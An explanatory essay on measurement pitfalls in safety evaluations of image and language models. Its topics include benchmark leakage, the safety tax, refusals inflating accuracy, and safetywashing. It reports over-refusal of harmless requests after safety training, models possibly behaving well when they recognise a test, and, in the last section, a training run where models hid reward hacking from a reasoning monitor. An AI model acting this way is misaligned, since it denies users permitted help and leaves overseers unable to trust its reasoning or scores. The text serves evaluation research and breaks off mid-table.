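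If the preserved concepts come from COCO, a good COCO score may only show that the method protected what it was designed to protect. Four methods differ in how close they come to this:

| Method and erased concept | What it preserves | COCO captions in the test | FID before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE, five artists | Names of other artists | 30,000 | 14.49 → 14.30 |
| MACE, nudity | Embeddings computed from COCO | 30,000 | 14.04 → 13.42 |
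| AdvUnlearn, nudity | 243 prompts naming objects | 10,000 | 16.70 → 19.34 |
| PARSE, nudity | Most of the model's vocabulary | 5,000 | 14.23 → 14.24 |

UCE seems to avoid this problem. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) preserved other artists when they erased artists, and explicitly preserved nothing when they erased objects. The small FID improvement after erasing five artists therefore didn't come from preserving test captions. That 1.3% improvement could be sampling noise, and erasing ten artists worsened FID to 15.56.

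AdvUnlearn is a partial case of leakage. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) put object names from ImageNet or COCO into the template "a photo of [OBJECT CLASS]". These prompts can cover the same objects as COCO's captions, but they don't reuse the captions. FID still got worse, so there is no gain to explain, although the damage might have looked greater on a less familiar test.

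MACE comes closest to leakage. Lu and colleagues use a formula much like UCE's and compute the preserved embeddings from MS-COCO by default. They test the edited model on captions from MS-COCO's validation set. They don't say which split they used when they describe the formula, so the test captions may be among the preserved ones. Even if they preserved only training captions, those describe the same kind of everyday photograph as the test captions.

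This overlap can't by itself explain why MACE's FID fell below the base model's. The formula keeps the edited model close to the base model's output, so perfect preservation would leave FID at the base model's 14.04. Overlap could still contribute indirectly, by preventing damage that would otherwise hide a metric artifact. For example, if an artifact lowered FID by 1.0 and damage from the edit raised it by 0.8, FID would fall by only 0.2. If the method protected the test captions from that damage, FID would fall by the full 1.0.

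Leakage of this kind is more likely to hide harm. For example, suppose a layer computes one number from three features, and an unwanted concept uses all three equally. To lower the concept's output by 3, the smallest edit reduces each feature's weight by 1. A harmless prompt that uses only one feature then shifts by 1. If the test captions use only the first feature and the method preserves them, the other two weights must each fall by 1.5. The test then detects no damage, but prompts that use only one of the other features shift by 1.5 instead of 1. Real layers have hundreds of features, so an edit can more easily avoid affecting harmless prompts, but the same problem can occur on a smaller scale.

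### The case for preservation training

Developers have good reasons to use a retain set. Zhang and colleagues found that erasing nudity with ESD raised FID from 16.70 to 18.18. Also training the model against attacks raised it to 26.48, and adding a retain set lowered it to 19.88. They borrowed the idea from image classification, where extra data had helped models resist attacks without losing accuracy.

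Zhang and colleagues argue that the retain set trains the model to keep generating ordinary content, not to draw particular objects. As evidence, they show that the edited model could still draw objects outside the set, such as a toilet and a cassette player. They also used a language model to remove prompts related to the erased concept, so that preserving ordinary ability wouldn't undo the erasure.

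Preserving material causes leakage only when researchers use the same material, or something very close to it, as evidence that the model kept its general ability. When Gandikota and colleagues erased artists' styles, they avoided this by also testing artists they had neither erased nor preserved. UCE disturbed those artists' styles less than rival methods did, which is better evidence than a test on the preserved artists.

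COCO captions aren't necessary for preservation either. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, introduced PARSE, which searches the model's vocabulary for words that evoke the unwanted concept and preserves the rest. PARSE's FID on COCO was almost identical to the base model's. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) fills UCE's preservation set with unrelated words for objects and styles. Rerunning MACE with preserved embeddings from a source like these would show how much its COCO scores depend on using COCO captions for preservation.

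### Training on prompts like those in the test

SafeDiffusion-R1 is the clearest example of training that resembles the test. Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model generates 16 images, and HPSv2, a network that predicts human preferences, scores how well each image matches the prompt. Training then makes images like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

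For an unsafe prompt, rewarding a close match would encourage nudity. The method therefore changes the prompt's embedding before scoring:

steered embedding = (z + αv) / ‖z + αv‖

Here z is the prompt's embedding, v is a direction from unsafe descriptions towards safe ones, and α is 0.5. If a prompt's cosine with v is −0.3, steering raises it to about 0.2, so a safe image earns a higher reward. Harmless prompts keep their original embeddings, so the model also gets ordinary training in following them.

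Kumar and colleagues used about 1,900 nudity prompts. In one version they added more than 7,100 prompts from a set that they describe as similar to GenEval, covering skills such as counting and placing objects. They then tested both versions on GenEval, with four images per prompt (2,212 in all):

| GenEval task | Base model | Nudity prompts only | Nudity and GenEval-like prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
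| One object | 97.81 | 96.88 | 99.06 |
| Two objects | 39.65 | 43.94 | 61.36 |
| Counting | 31.56 | 35.00 | 30.00 |
| Colours | 74.73 | 78.19 | 76.33 |
| Position | 3.00 | 4.00 | 9.75 |
| Matching colours to objects | 5.75 | 6.75 | 10.50 |
| Average | 42.08 | 44.12 | 47.83 |

The full version gained 5.75 points, and the version trained only on nudity prompts gained 2.04, or 35% of that. The other 65% appeared only when training included GenEval-like prompts. Most of the full gain came from drawing two objects together, where the score rose by almost 22 points. Counting got slightly worse, even though the added prompts covered it.

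The smaller gain, 2.04 points, may be noise. If all 2,212 images were independent, the difference between two equally good models would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and 95% of such differences would be smaller than about 2.1 points. The 3.71-point difference between the two trained versions is well above that limit.

That calculation leaves out the randomness of training, which can't be measured from one score per version. If retraining changed each version's score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, including image noise. A gap of 3.71 points could then easily be luck. Training each version several times would show whether the 65% estimate is stable.

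Repeated runs still wouldn't show why the added prompts helped. The full version had nearly five times as many prompts, and any large set of harmless prompts might have helped. A fair comparison would add 7,100 harmless prompts that don't resemble GenEval's. Training on the GenEval-like prompts alone would show whether the safety part contributed anything.

Other versions make the 65% harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues report a GenEval score of 48.8 for a version trained on more than 30,000 varied safety prompts, apparently without the GenEval-like ones. If so, a gain of this size didn't require training on test-like prompts. Another version used the GenEval-like prompts but defined the safe direction with different descriptions, and its score fell to 10.8.

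Whether the test-like training counts as leakage depends on the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan allow training and test data to be related if the claim covers only data related in the same way. The results support the claim that SafeDiffusion-R1 got better at GenEval-style prompts, which is useful because people do ask for two objects in one picture. Claiming that it got better at composition in general requires a test built differently, such as T2I-CompBench++. Kumar and colleagues labeled the extra training in their results and also reported the version without it, so readers can compare the two.

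### Should a mismatch with COCO excuse a worse FID?

SafeDiffusion-R1's FID on COCO-3K worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, a 40% increase that is far too large to be seed noise. Kumar and colleagues mainly blame their use of synthetic training images, which they say created a mismatch with COCO's photographs. They treat FID as a sign of how far the images have shifted, not as a direct measure of how good they look.

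This explanation is plausible because training for predicted preference could raise FID, just as stronger guidance does. But Kumar and colleagues support their claim of high visual quality mainly with a comparison on three unsafe prompts, which can't show whether pictures of everyday scenes got worse. CLIP score barely changed on COCO, from 0.313 to 0.311, so the images matched their captions about as well as before, but they could have lost realism.

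They also argue that rival methods often achieve lower FID by losing variety, smoothing textures or shifting towards simpler images that resemble the test dataset. Their own results offer little support for this, because none of the rivals in their COCO-3K comparison had a lower FID than the base model. UCE scored 37.41 and SPM 38.05, roughly what we would expect if these methods had left ordinary images unchanged.

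The proposed causes don't fit COCO well either, because less varied, simpler or blurrier pictures should usually score worse against its photographs.

FID did fall for some methods, such as MACE and DES, but drift towards the reference photographs can lower FID without improving the images. A fall of 0.62 therefore isn't evidence of better pictures. Drift away from the photographs can likewise raise FID without making the images worse, so a rise of 14.93 doesn't prove that quality fell, though it isn't evidence that quality survived either. Measuring both models against a second set of photographs would test the explanation here too.

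Kumar and colleagues do accept a high FID as evidence that EraseDiff, which scored 307.70 in the same comparison, badly degraded ordinary images. That conclusion is safer because EraseDiff's CLIP score also fell sharply, to 0.179.

### Using the same model to train and to score

Kumar and colleagues also used HPSv2 to track progress in their main chart. Since training rewarded high HPSv2 scores, a rising curve shows that the training worked as designed, but it's weak evidence that people would like the pictures more.

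Suppose a scorer's rating is an image's true quality plus an unrelated error, each with a standard deviation of 1. If we pick the highest-rated of 16 images, its rating will be about 2.5 points above average, but only half of that will come from quality. The other half will be error in the image's favour. A second scorer with unrelated errors would rate the same image about 1.25 points above average. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, so it can teach a model to exploit the scorer's errors.

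CLIP score isn't a fully independent check because HPSv2 is a CLIP-style model. In a separate comparison of rewards, SafeDiffusion-R1 raised CLIP score from 27.07 to 28.74 while FID worsened from 90.91 to 98.52. GenEval is a more independent check because it uses an object detector.

Using the same model in an intervention and its evaluation matters less when that model plays a small part in the edit. PARSE uses CLIP to check whether a word's images contain the unwanted concept, and Saha and colleagues also use CLIP score to evaluate the results. After erasing nudity, the CLIP score was 31.30 with the check and 30.90 without it. FID also improved with the check, from 15.05 to 14.24, so the benefit probably isn't just an error shared by the filter and the scorer. Saha and colleagues also report that PARSE works similarly when another model replaces CLIP.

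Another of their tests is more circular, because it measured how well PARSE preserved about 40,000 concepts that the method's own search had selected for preservation. The test would be more convincing if someone else had chosen the concepts.

### Choosing settings on the test set

*Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a review of cancer biomarkers, counts tuning a model's settings on test-set performance as leakage. The model never trains on the test data, but the researchers use the model's test scores to adjust it.

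Erasure methods have many settings that affect the results, and test material can leak in when researchers tune them. Zhang and colleagues searched between 0 and 1 for the weight to give the retain set, and settled on 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.7 increased CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 but also made attacks more successful. If a search like this uses the captions and attacks from the final test, the chosen weight will suit those particular captions and attacks, and the model will probably do a little worse on new ones.

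Kumar and colleagues chose their steering strength by the rate of nudity on validation prompts. This is the usual way to avoid leakage, and it works if the validation prompts don't overlap with the test prompts.

COCO is harder to protect because its captions are public. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that organisers of modelling competitions hide the test data until the end, whereas researchers usually have the whole dataset while they build their models. Even a lab that never tunes on COCO may copy a design that others kept because it scored well there. New captions, written after the lab has fixed its settings, would avoid both problems if the lab used them only once.

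## Do language models show the same pattern?

Language models usually score lower on general tests after safety training. Some papers report gains instead, and most of the recent gains are small, like the FID gains in the image papers. Test scores are easier to interpret than FID in one respect, because test questions have right answers. But a score can still rise when the model hasn't learned anything, for example if it declines to answer questions it would have got wrong.

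### Losses and gains in 2022

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method uses people's judgements of the model's answers to train a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to earn high rewards. One version was also trained on more of the kind of text GPT-3 originally learned from. Because the training data prioritised helpfulness over refusing harmful requests, this was alignment training in a broad sense, not a pure safety intervention.

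The table gives scores for the largest model, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | Skill | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF plus original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Finding answers in a passage | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP | Reasoning about a passage | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| WMT 2015 | French to English | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
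| RTE | Judging whether a conclusion follows | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

RLHF lowered GPT-3's score on SQuADv2 by about 20 points but raised its score on RTE by 14. Although RTE has only 277 questions, a 14-point gain is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of the losses may come from phrasing. SQuADv2 and DROP give credit for words shared with a short reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44" and a model replies "The second largest group was 25 to 44", the reply is correct but earns only about 55% of the credit. With four worked examples in the prompt, the version also trained on original text scored 69.93 on SQuADv2, against GPT-3's 69.75. Plain RLHF still trailed by 18 points, so the examples did not remove all the losses.

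*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes training Anthropic's models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Small models did worse on general tests after this training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on six of seven tests, but not on the trivia test TriviaQA.

The larger models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and stayed about the same when it contained some. This suggests that RLHF mainly taught them what a question was asking for, which a few examples could also have taught the base model. The coding results fit this explanation. RLHF made the larger models better at writing Python, but giving the base model a good prompt worked slightly better. Bai and colleagues also caution that their multiple-choice format helped large models and hurt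 small ones, which exaggerated the difference between them.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 safety examples and compared two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful request with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning.

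| s1.1-32B | AIME24 (maths) | GPQA (science) | MATH500 (maths) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |

SafeChain's developers had reported that it improved some reasoning scores, but Huang and colleagues found losses on all three tests. The loss was much smaller for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which dropped 1.01 points on GPQA, or two of 198 questions. SafeChain's reasoning also came from a DeepSeek-R1 model, so Huang and colleagues suggest that safety data does less damage when it resembles the model's own writing.

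Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Their method, DGR, has the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. The smaller s1.1-7B model averaged 57.8 on reasoning before safety training. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples cut this to 18.5, but training on the rewritten ones cut it only to 48.7. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model generate its own safety data from the start, and reports better safety than a common reinforcement-learning method, with comparable reasoning performance.

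Part of the tax may be refusals. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B complied with only 49.8% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, down from 100%. Xie and colleagues found that their models often repeated stock refusals from the safety data, which they say is why the models' answers to maths problems shared so little wording with the base model's. A model that refuses an algebra problem scores zero on it even if it could have solved it. Counting the refusals would show how much of the fall on MATH500, from 81.4 to 10.2, came from lost ability.

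### Gains reported in 2026

Xie and colleagues also report a gain after combining DGR with QLoRA, a lighter training method that adjusts a small set of added weights. The average safety score rose from 38.3 to 98.7, and the average reasoning score from 57.8 to 59.2.

Another of their runs works as an accidental placebo. QLoRA training on the original safety examples left all three main safety scores unchanged, so the model seems to have learned very little from it. Yet its GPQA score rose from 39.9 to 43.4, a gain of seven questions. With DGR, the score reached 44.9, only three questions more.

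If the scores are independent, the 1.4-point gain in the reasoning average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, mostly because GPQA has only 198 questions. The result is good evidence that DGR with QLoRA avoids a large drop in reasoning performance, but hardly any evidence that it improves reasoning.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning for safety on four models ranging from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The general average rose from 45.94 to 47.39 for the smallest model, fell from 65.50 to 64.82 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and rose from 73.35 to 73.84 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The largest model's MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

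The smallest model gained an average of 1.45 points across five tests. One of them, AIME24, has 30 questions, and the model got one more right. That question raised its AIME24 score by 3.33 points and its average by 0.67, nearly half the gain.

SAVeR² also trains on maths and coding problems, so even a reliable gain might come from those problems rather than from the safety training. When Sun, Liu and colleagues left them out, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 on MATH500 and 30.13 on a coding test, below the base model's 92.8 and 39.76. With the problems included, it scored 93.06 and 33.73.

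The method also removes the part of each safety update that conflicts with reasoning. If g is the gradient for safety and r is the gradient for reasoning, the corrected safety gradient is

g − (min(0, ⟨g, r⟩) / ‖r‖²) × r

For example, if g is (1, −1) and r is (0, 1), their inner product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (1, 0). The safety update then no longer worsens reasoning, at least for small steps and on the problems used in training. This is a reason to expect a smaller tax, but not to expect reasoning to improve.

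Sun, Liu and colleagues define the tax as the fall in reasoning performance, or zero if performance rises. Under this definition, noise alone produces a positive average tax. If a method has no effect and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the average tax will be about 0.56 points, because chance gains count as zero and can't cancel chance losses.

### Unlearning

Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a language model, much as concept erasure removes a concept from an image model. It can also do a lot of damage to the model's other knowledge. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) reports results for gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the unwanted material. Accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 64.65% to 26.79%, close to guessing, and accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, fell from 58.45%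 to 40.83%.

Other methods barely change the scores on standard tests, but those tests can miss damage. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) describes a search for questions that the base model could answer and the unlearned models could not. The unlearned models gave extremely poor answers to 98.7% of the test cases on topics unrelated to the removed material. Because the search targeted failures, this percentage doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Still, the result shows that a steady MMLU score is weak evidence that a model lost only the removed material.

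*UCD* (2025) reports that its unlearning method improved usefulness, and attributes this to contrastive decoding, a way of choosing each word by comparing the predictions of different models. If so, the gain comes from the decoding, not the unlearning. A fair comparison would apply similar decoding to the base model without removing any knowledge.

### When refusals leave the denominator

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After safety training, it refuses 100 of the 1,000, including 50 it used to get right, and answers the rest as before, so it now gets 650 right. Its accuracy appears to rise by 2.2 points, to 72.2%, if we count only the 900 questions it answered, but it falls by 5 points, to 65%, if we count all 1,000.

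More generally, if a model had accuracy a, and now refuses a share r of the questions on which it had accuracy b, then

accuracy on answered questions = (a − r × b) / (1 − r)

This is higher than a whenever b is lower than a. A model can therefore raise its score just by refusing questions that are harder than average. Refusing them may be useful, since a wrong answer can be worse than none, but it doesn't increase the model's knowledge.

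Ouyang and colleagues gave models 817 questions that test truthfulness and told them to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. RLHF raised a 6-billion-parameter model's share of true answers from 41.4% to 92.8%, because the model mostly stopped making claims that could be false. The share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 21.2% to 18.7%.

Safety scores can have the same problem. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. One test, InjecAgent, measures whether an agent resists instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. The score counts only valid outputs, whose share ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. They calculated lower and upper limits by treating every invalid output as a failure and then as a success. For example,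 if an agent resisted 90% of attacks in the 38.7% of cases that counted, its true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 96%.

### Parsers and automated judges

A program called a parser usually extracts the model's answer from its output before the answer is scored. If the parser is designed to read a single letter and the model writes a paragraph, a correct answer may count as wrong.

Suppose the base model gets 75% of questions right, but the parser can read only 90% of its answers, so it scores 67.5%. Safety training lowers its true accuracy to 72% but makes its answers tidier, so the parser can read 98% of them. The score rises to 70.6%, although the model has become worse at the task. Training that makes answers wordier would instead exaggerate the loss in accuracy.

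In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found evidence that format matters this much when they compared their rankings of models with those from an earlier project, HELM. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.74 on ten tests, but the correlation was only 0.25 on four tests where models had to write an answer that exactly matched a label. Desai and colleagues think the main reason was that HELM's prompts included worked examples, which show a model how to format its answer, and theirs did not.

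A length limit can have a similar effect. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) for thinking and answering together. A reasoning model that runs out of tokens before answering gets no credit, so safety training that shortened its reasoning could raise its score. A problem like this may have lowered the base model's results. The base model scored 81.4 on MATH500, where an ordinary chat model scored 19.2, but only 28.7 on the general exam MMLU-Pro, where the chat model scored 57.4.

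Researchers often use another language model to judge open-ended answers. These judges tend to give higher scores to answers that are longer or have a polished tone, and safety training can change both length and tone. Training against an automated judge makes this measurement error worse. Bai and colleagues split their human feedback in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one to train the language model and the other only to check it. After about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so some of the apparent improvement was specific to that judge.

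AI judges may also affect how closely tests agree with each other. Desai and colleagues examined what predicts whether two tests rank models in the same order. The use of an AI judge in both tests was a strong predictor (coefficient 0.526), but whether the tests were meant to measure the same thing was not (−0.058). The judges may prefer the same style, or the models may differ in a real skill, such as writing, that tests with AI judges all require.

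### Benchmark questions in the training data

Language models learn from web text, which can include test questions and their answers. This contamination raises scores, but if it happened before the intervention, it raises them for both the base model and the changed model. It usually creates a false gain only if the questions are in the material added during the intervention.

Suppose this material contains 25 of a test's 500 questions. If the base model answered 70% of them correctly and the changed model has memorised them all, its score rises by 1.5 points, which is as large as the gains from DGR and SAVeR². Safety examples are unlikely to include maths exams, but a method that adds maths and coding problems to protect reasoning could easily include some test questions or close copies of them.

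Contamination can also make safety training seem to reduce capability more than it does. If the base model had memorised some test answers and safety training disrupts its recall of them, its score will fall even though it reasons as well as before.

Searching the added data for the test questions is easy, but it may miss reworded copies. Splitting data by source helps with those. Ouyang and colleagues assigned each customer's prompts entirely to training or entirely to testing, because one customer's prompts are often similar. Questions written after the training data was collected carry even less risk of overlap.

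### Error bars for question benchmarks

Suppose a model answers 350 of 500 questions correctly before safety training and 360 after, so its accuracy rises from 70% to 72%. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 2.05 × √2, or 2.9 points, and the gain would be only 0.7 standard errors.

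But the two models answered the same questions, and probably agreed on most of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate error bars for language-model tests, including for paired comparisons of this kind. Suppose exactly one of the models is right on 8% of the questions, or 40. The changed model gained 25 and lost 15. The standard error of the difference is then

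√((0.08 − 0.02²) / 500) ≈ 1.26 points

The same gain is now about 1.6 standard errors, which is much closer to the usual threshold of 1.96 but still short of it. A two-point gain would reach the threshold with about 760 questions in a paired comparison, whereas independent runs would need about 4,000.

Besides adding questions, evaluators can reduce noise by asking each one several times. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this randomness typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, and recommends averaging over repeated answers.

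Suppose that two runs of the same model in the example disagree on 6% of questions. Most of the 8% disagreement between the models would then be random. Averaging ten answers per question would cut the standard error from 1.26 to about 0.72 points, so a two-point gain would be 2.8 standard errors. Sampling more answers without retraining the models still leaves out the randomness of training, as it does for image models.

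Published error bars may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported gain of 1.6 standard errors is actually between 0.6 and 1.0. Counting several paraphrases of a question as separate questions can make standard errors too small, because a model that fails one will probably fail the others. The same paper treats each group of paraphrases as a unit, and compares two samples from the same model to measure how large a difference appears when nothing has changed.

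### Safetywashing

The suspicious gains discussed so far were in general ability. A gain in safety can also be misleading if the safety test partly measures general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the title word to mean presenting ordinary capability progress as safety progress.

Researchers scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined the results into a single capability score that captured about 71% of the variation. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety test. MT-Bench, which uses an AI judge to rate conversations, had a correlation of 0.79, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, had 0.62. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Many other safety tests also had high correlations, so developers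 could improve their scores on these tests just by training a larger model.

This matters for papers that report better safety and better reasoning together. Extra training on maths might improve both scores even if the safety method contributes nothing.

However, a high correlation doesn't prove that a safety test is bad. More capable models may really be safer in some ways, and Ren and colleagues accept that such models are less likely to cause accidents. They argue that safety research should aim at properties that won't improve simply because models become more capable. They also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a test good.

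The correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, even if the models are unrelated. Smaller samples can be very unstable. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores among seven models, so those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

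### Later measurements

The studies from 2026 support a narrower version of the claim. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to one another. But for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was strongly negative. More capable models did worse on those tests, so developers couldn't train a larger model and present its capability gains as safety progress.

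One popular bias test, BBQ, seems to measure reasoning. In a typical question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

Tests of refusal show a different pattern. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety tests on 134 models and found that they measured three underlying abilities. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model can therefore score higher on the first two by refusing more requests of every kind, and researchers will see that it refuses more harmless ones only if they also run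 a test like OR-Bench-Hard.

The choice of score also matters. Wang, Han and colleagues studied R-Judge, which asks models to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The results had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU when accuracy on safe and unsafe records had equal weight, but only 0.16 when just the safe records were scored. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

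## When is a near-perfect safety score itself a warning?

Twyman's law applies to safety scores too. If an edited image model draws nudity for only 1% of the prompts written to elicit it, the edit may have worked very well, the detector may have missed the nudity, or the model may have stopped drawing people. A language model may also behave well because it recognises the test.

### Pictures with nobody in them

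Most papers on concept erasure count unsafe pictures with an automatic detector such as NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts. A picture of pure noise has none, so it counts as safe. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which strong steering destroyed the picture and NudeNet classified the result as safe.

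The paper used a different judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that can answer questions about pictures. It sorts pictures into four groups: no person, a fully covered person, partial exposure (which includes swimwear) and full nudity. The safety rate is the share of pictures in the fully covered and partial exposure groups, so a picture without a person doesn't count as a success.

Kil and colleagues then scored the same pictures with both tools. The table shows results for Ring-A-Bell, a set of 79 prompts designed to draw nudity out of protected models:

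| Model | Flagged by NudeNet | Full nudity (judge) | No person (judge) | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 63.3% | 50.6% | 3.8% | 45.6% |
| UCE | 53.2% | 49.4% | 3.8% | 46.8% |
| RECE | 8.9% | 0.0% | 45.6% | 54.4% |
| SAFREE | 8.9% | 11.4% | 5.1% | 83.5% |
| SAFREE + SGF | 1.3% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 84.8% |
| EBSG | 11.4% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 96.2% |

EBSG is Kil and colleagues' own method. During sampling, it checks whether the picture is heading towards nudity. If so, it finds the affected regions and steers only those regions towards a safe substitute, such as a clothed person. SAFREE and SGF also work during sampling, while RECE edits the model's weights.

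NudeNet flagged seven of RECE's pictures and seven of SAFREE's, so the two methods were equally safe by that measure. But 36 of RECE's 79 pictures had no person in them, compared with four of SAFREE's. The base model produced 40 fully nude pictures and RECE produced none, yet the number of pictures with a person who wasn't fully nude rose only from 36 to 43. The share of RECE's pictures without a person was lower on three other sets of prompts, at 28.5%, 8.5% and 4.2%.

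The usual quality checks did not detect this because they used harmless prompts. On COCO captions, RECE's CLIP score was 0.255, compared with 0.268 for the base model. Its FID, measured here against the base model's pictures, was 10.33, slightly better than UCE's 11.45, even though UCE lost no more people than the base model did. TIFA, which exposed DES's losses on harmless prompts, would also miss this problem unless researchers ran it on sensitive prompts too.

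Kil and colleagues found a similar pattern for self-harm, using another detector, Q16, on pictures from 60 prompts. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion cut flagged pictures from 49 to 8, but the judge's safety rate fell from 43.3% to 5.0% (three pictures). The other 57 pictures either clearly showed self-harm or had nothing to do with it. Since Q16 flagged only 8, most of the 57 were probably irrelevant.

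Pictures without a person can still be coherent. In some extra tests of EBSG, Kil and colleagues inspected every picture with this label and found that all were coherent but showed something other than the requested scene. Some of RECE's 36 may also be coherent pictures of something else. They might satisfy a company that only wants to block nudity, but they aren't evidence that the method removes nudity and keeps the rest of the scene.

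### Can the new judge be trusted?

Kil and colleagues designed both the judge's instructions and the method that came out best. Based on NudeNet counts, SAFREE with SGF was the safest method on Ring-A-Bell, and RECE and SAFREE alone were also safer than EBSG.

Twenty volunteers labelled 400 pictures covering eight kinds of harm as a check on the judge. The judge matched the majority on 62.2% of the 328 pictures that received at least three votes, or 82.6% if the two middle groups count as one. With those groups merged, agreement on sexual content was 93.0%.

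The judge's most reliable label was the one for irrelevant pictures. The judge used it 79 times in this study, and the human majority agreed every time. The judge was much worse at identifying serious violations, and people agreed with only 32 of the 85 it reported. The evidence that RECE's pictures often lacked a person is therefore strong, but the judge's counts of remaining harm may be too high.

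On a set of 151 prompts, NudeNet flagged 9 pictures from SAFREE with SGF, while the judge found full nudity in 39. People would have to look at the pictures to tell whether NudeNet missed about 30 nude ones or the judge was too strict.

A detector's own errors can also show that a score is too good. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, compared a combination of two detectors with the majority vote of three people on 250 pictures. For nudity, the detectors flagged 12% of the safe pictures and missed 10% of the unsafe ones. If a share p of a model's pictures is unsafe, the expected share flagged is

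0.90 × p + 0.12 × (1 − p)

A perfectly safe model would therefore have 12% of its pictures flagged, and a model with 5% unsafe pictures would have about 16% flagged. A result of 1% is lower than even a perfectly safe model should get. The most likely explanation is that the model's pictures differ from those in the check, perhaps because everyone in them wears a heavy coat or they contain no people. Alternatively, the safe pictures in the check may have been unusually close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

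### Penalties that remove the sign

Training can also lower a safety score's count of bad behaviour by removing the visible sign of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The bad behaviour was reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a high grade without properly doing the task.

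During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone monitoring for those words would have concluded that hacking had fallen sharply. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and, going by the 26% figure, 126 at the end:

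| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
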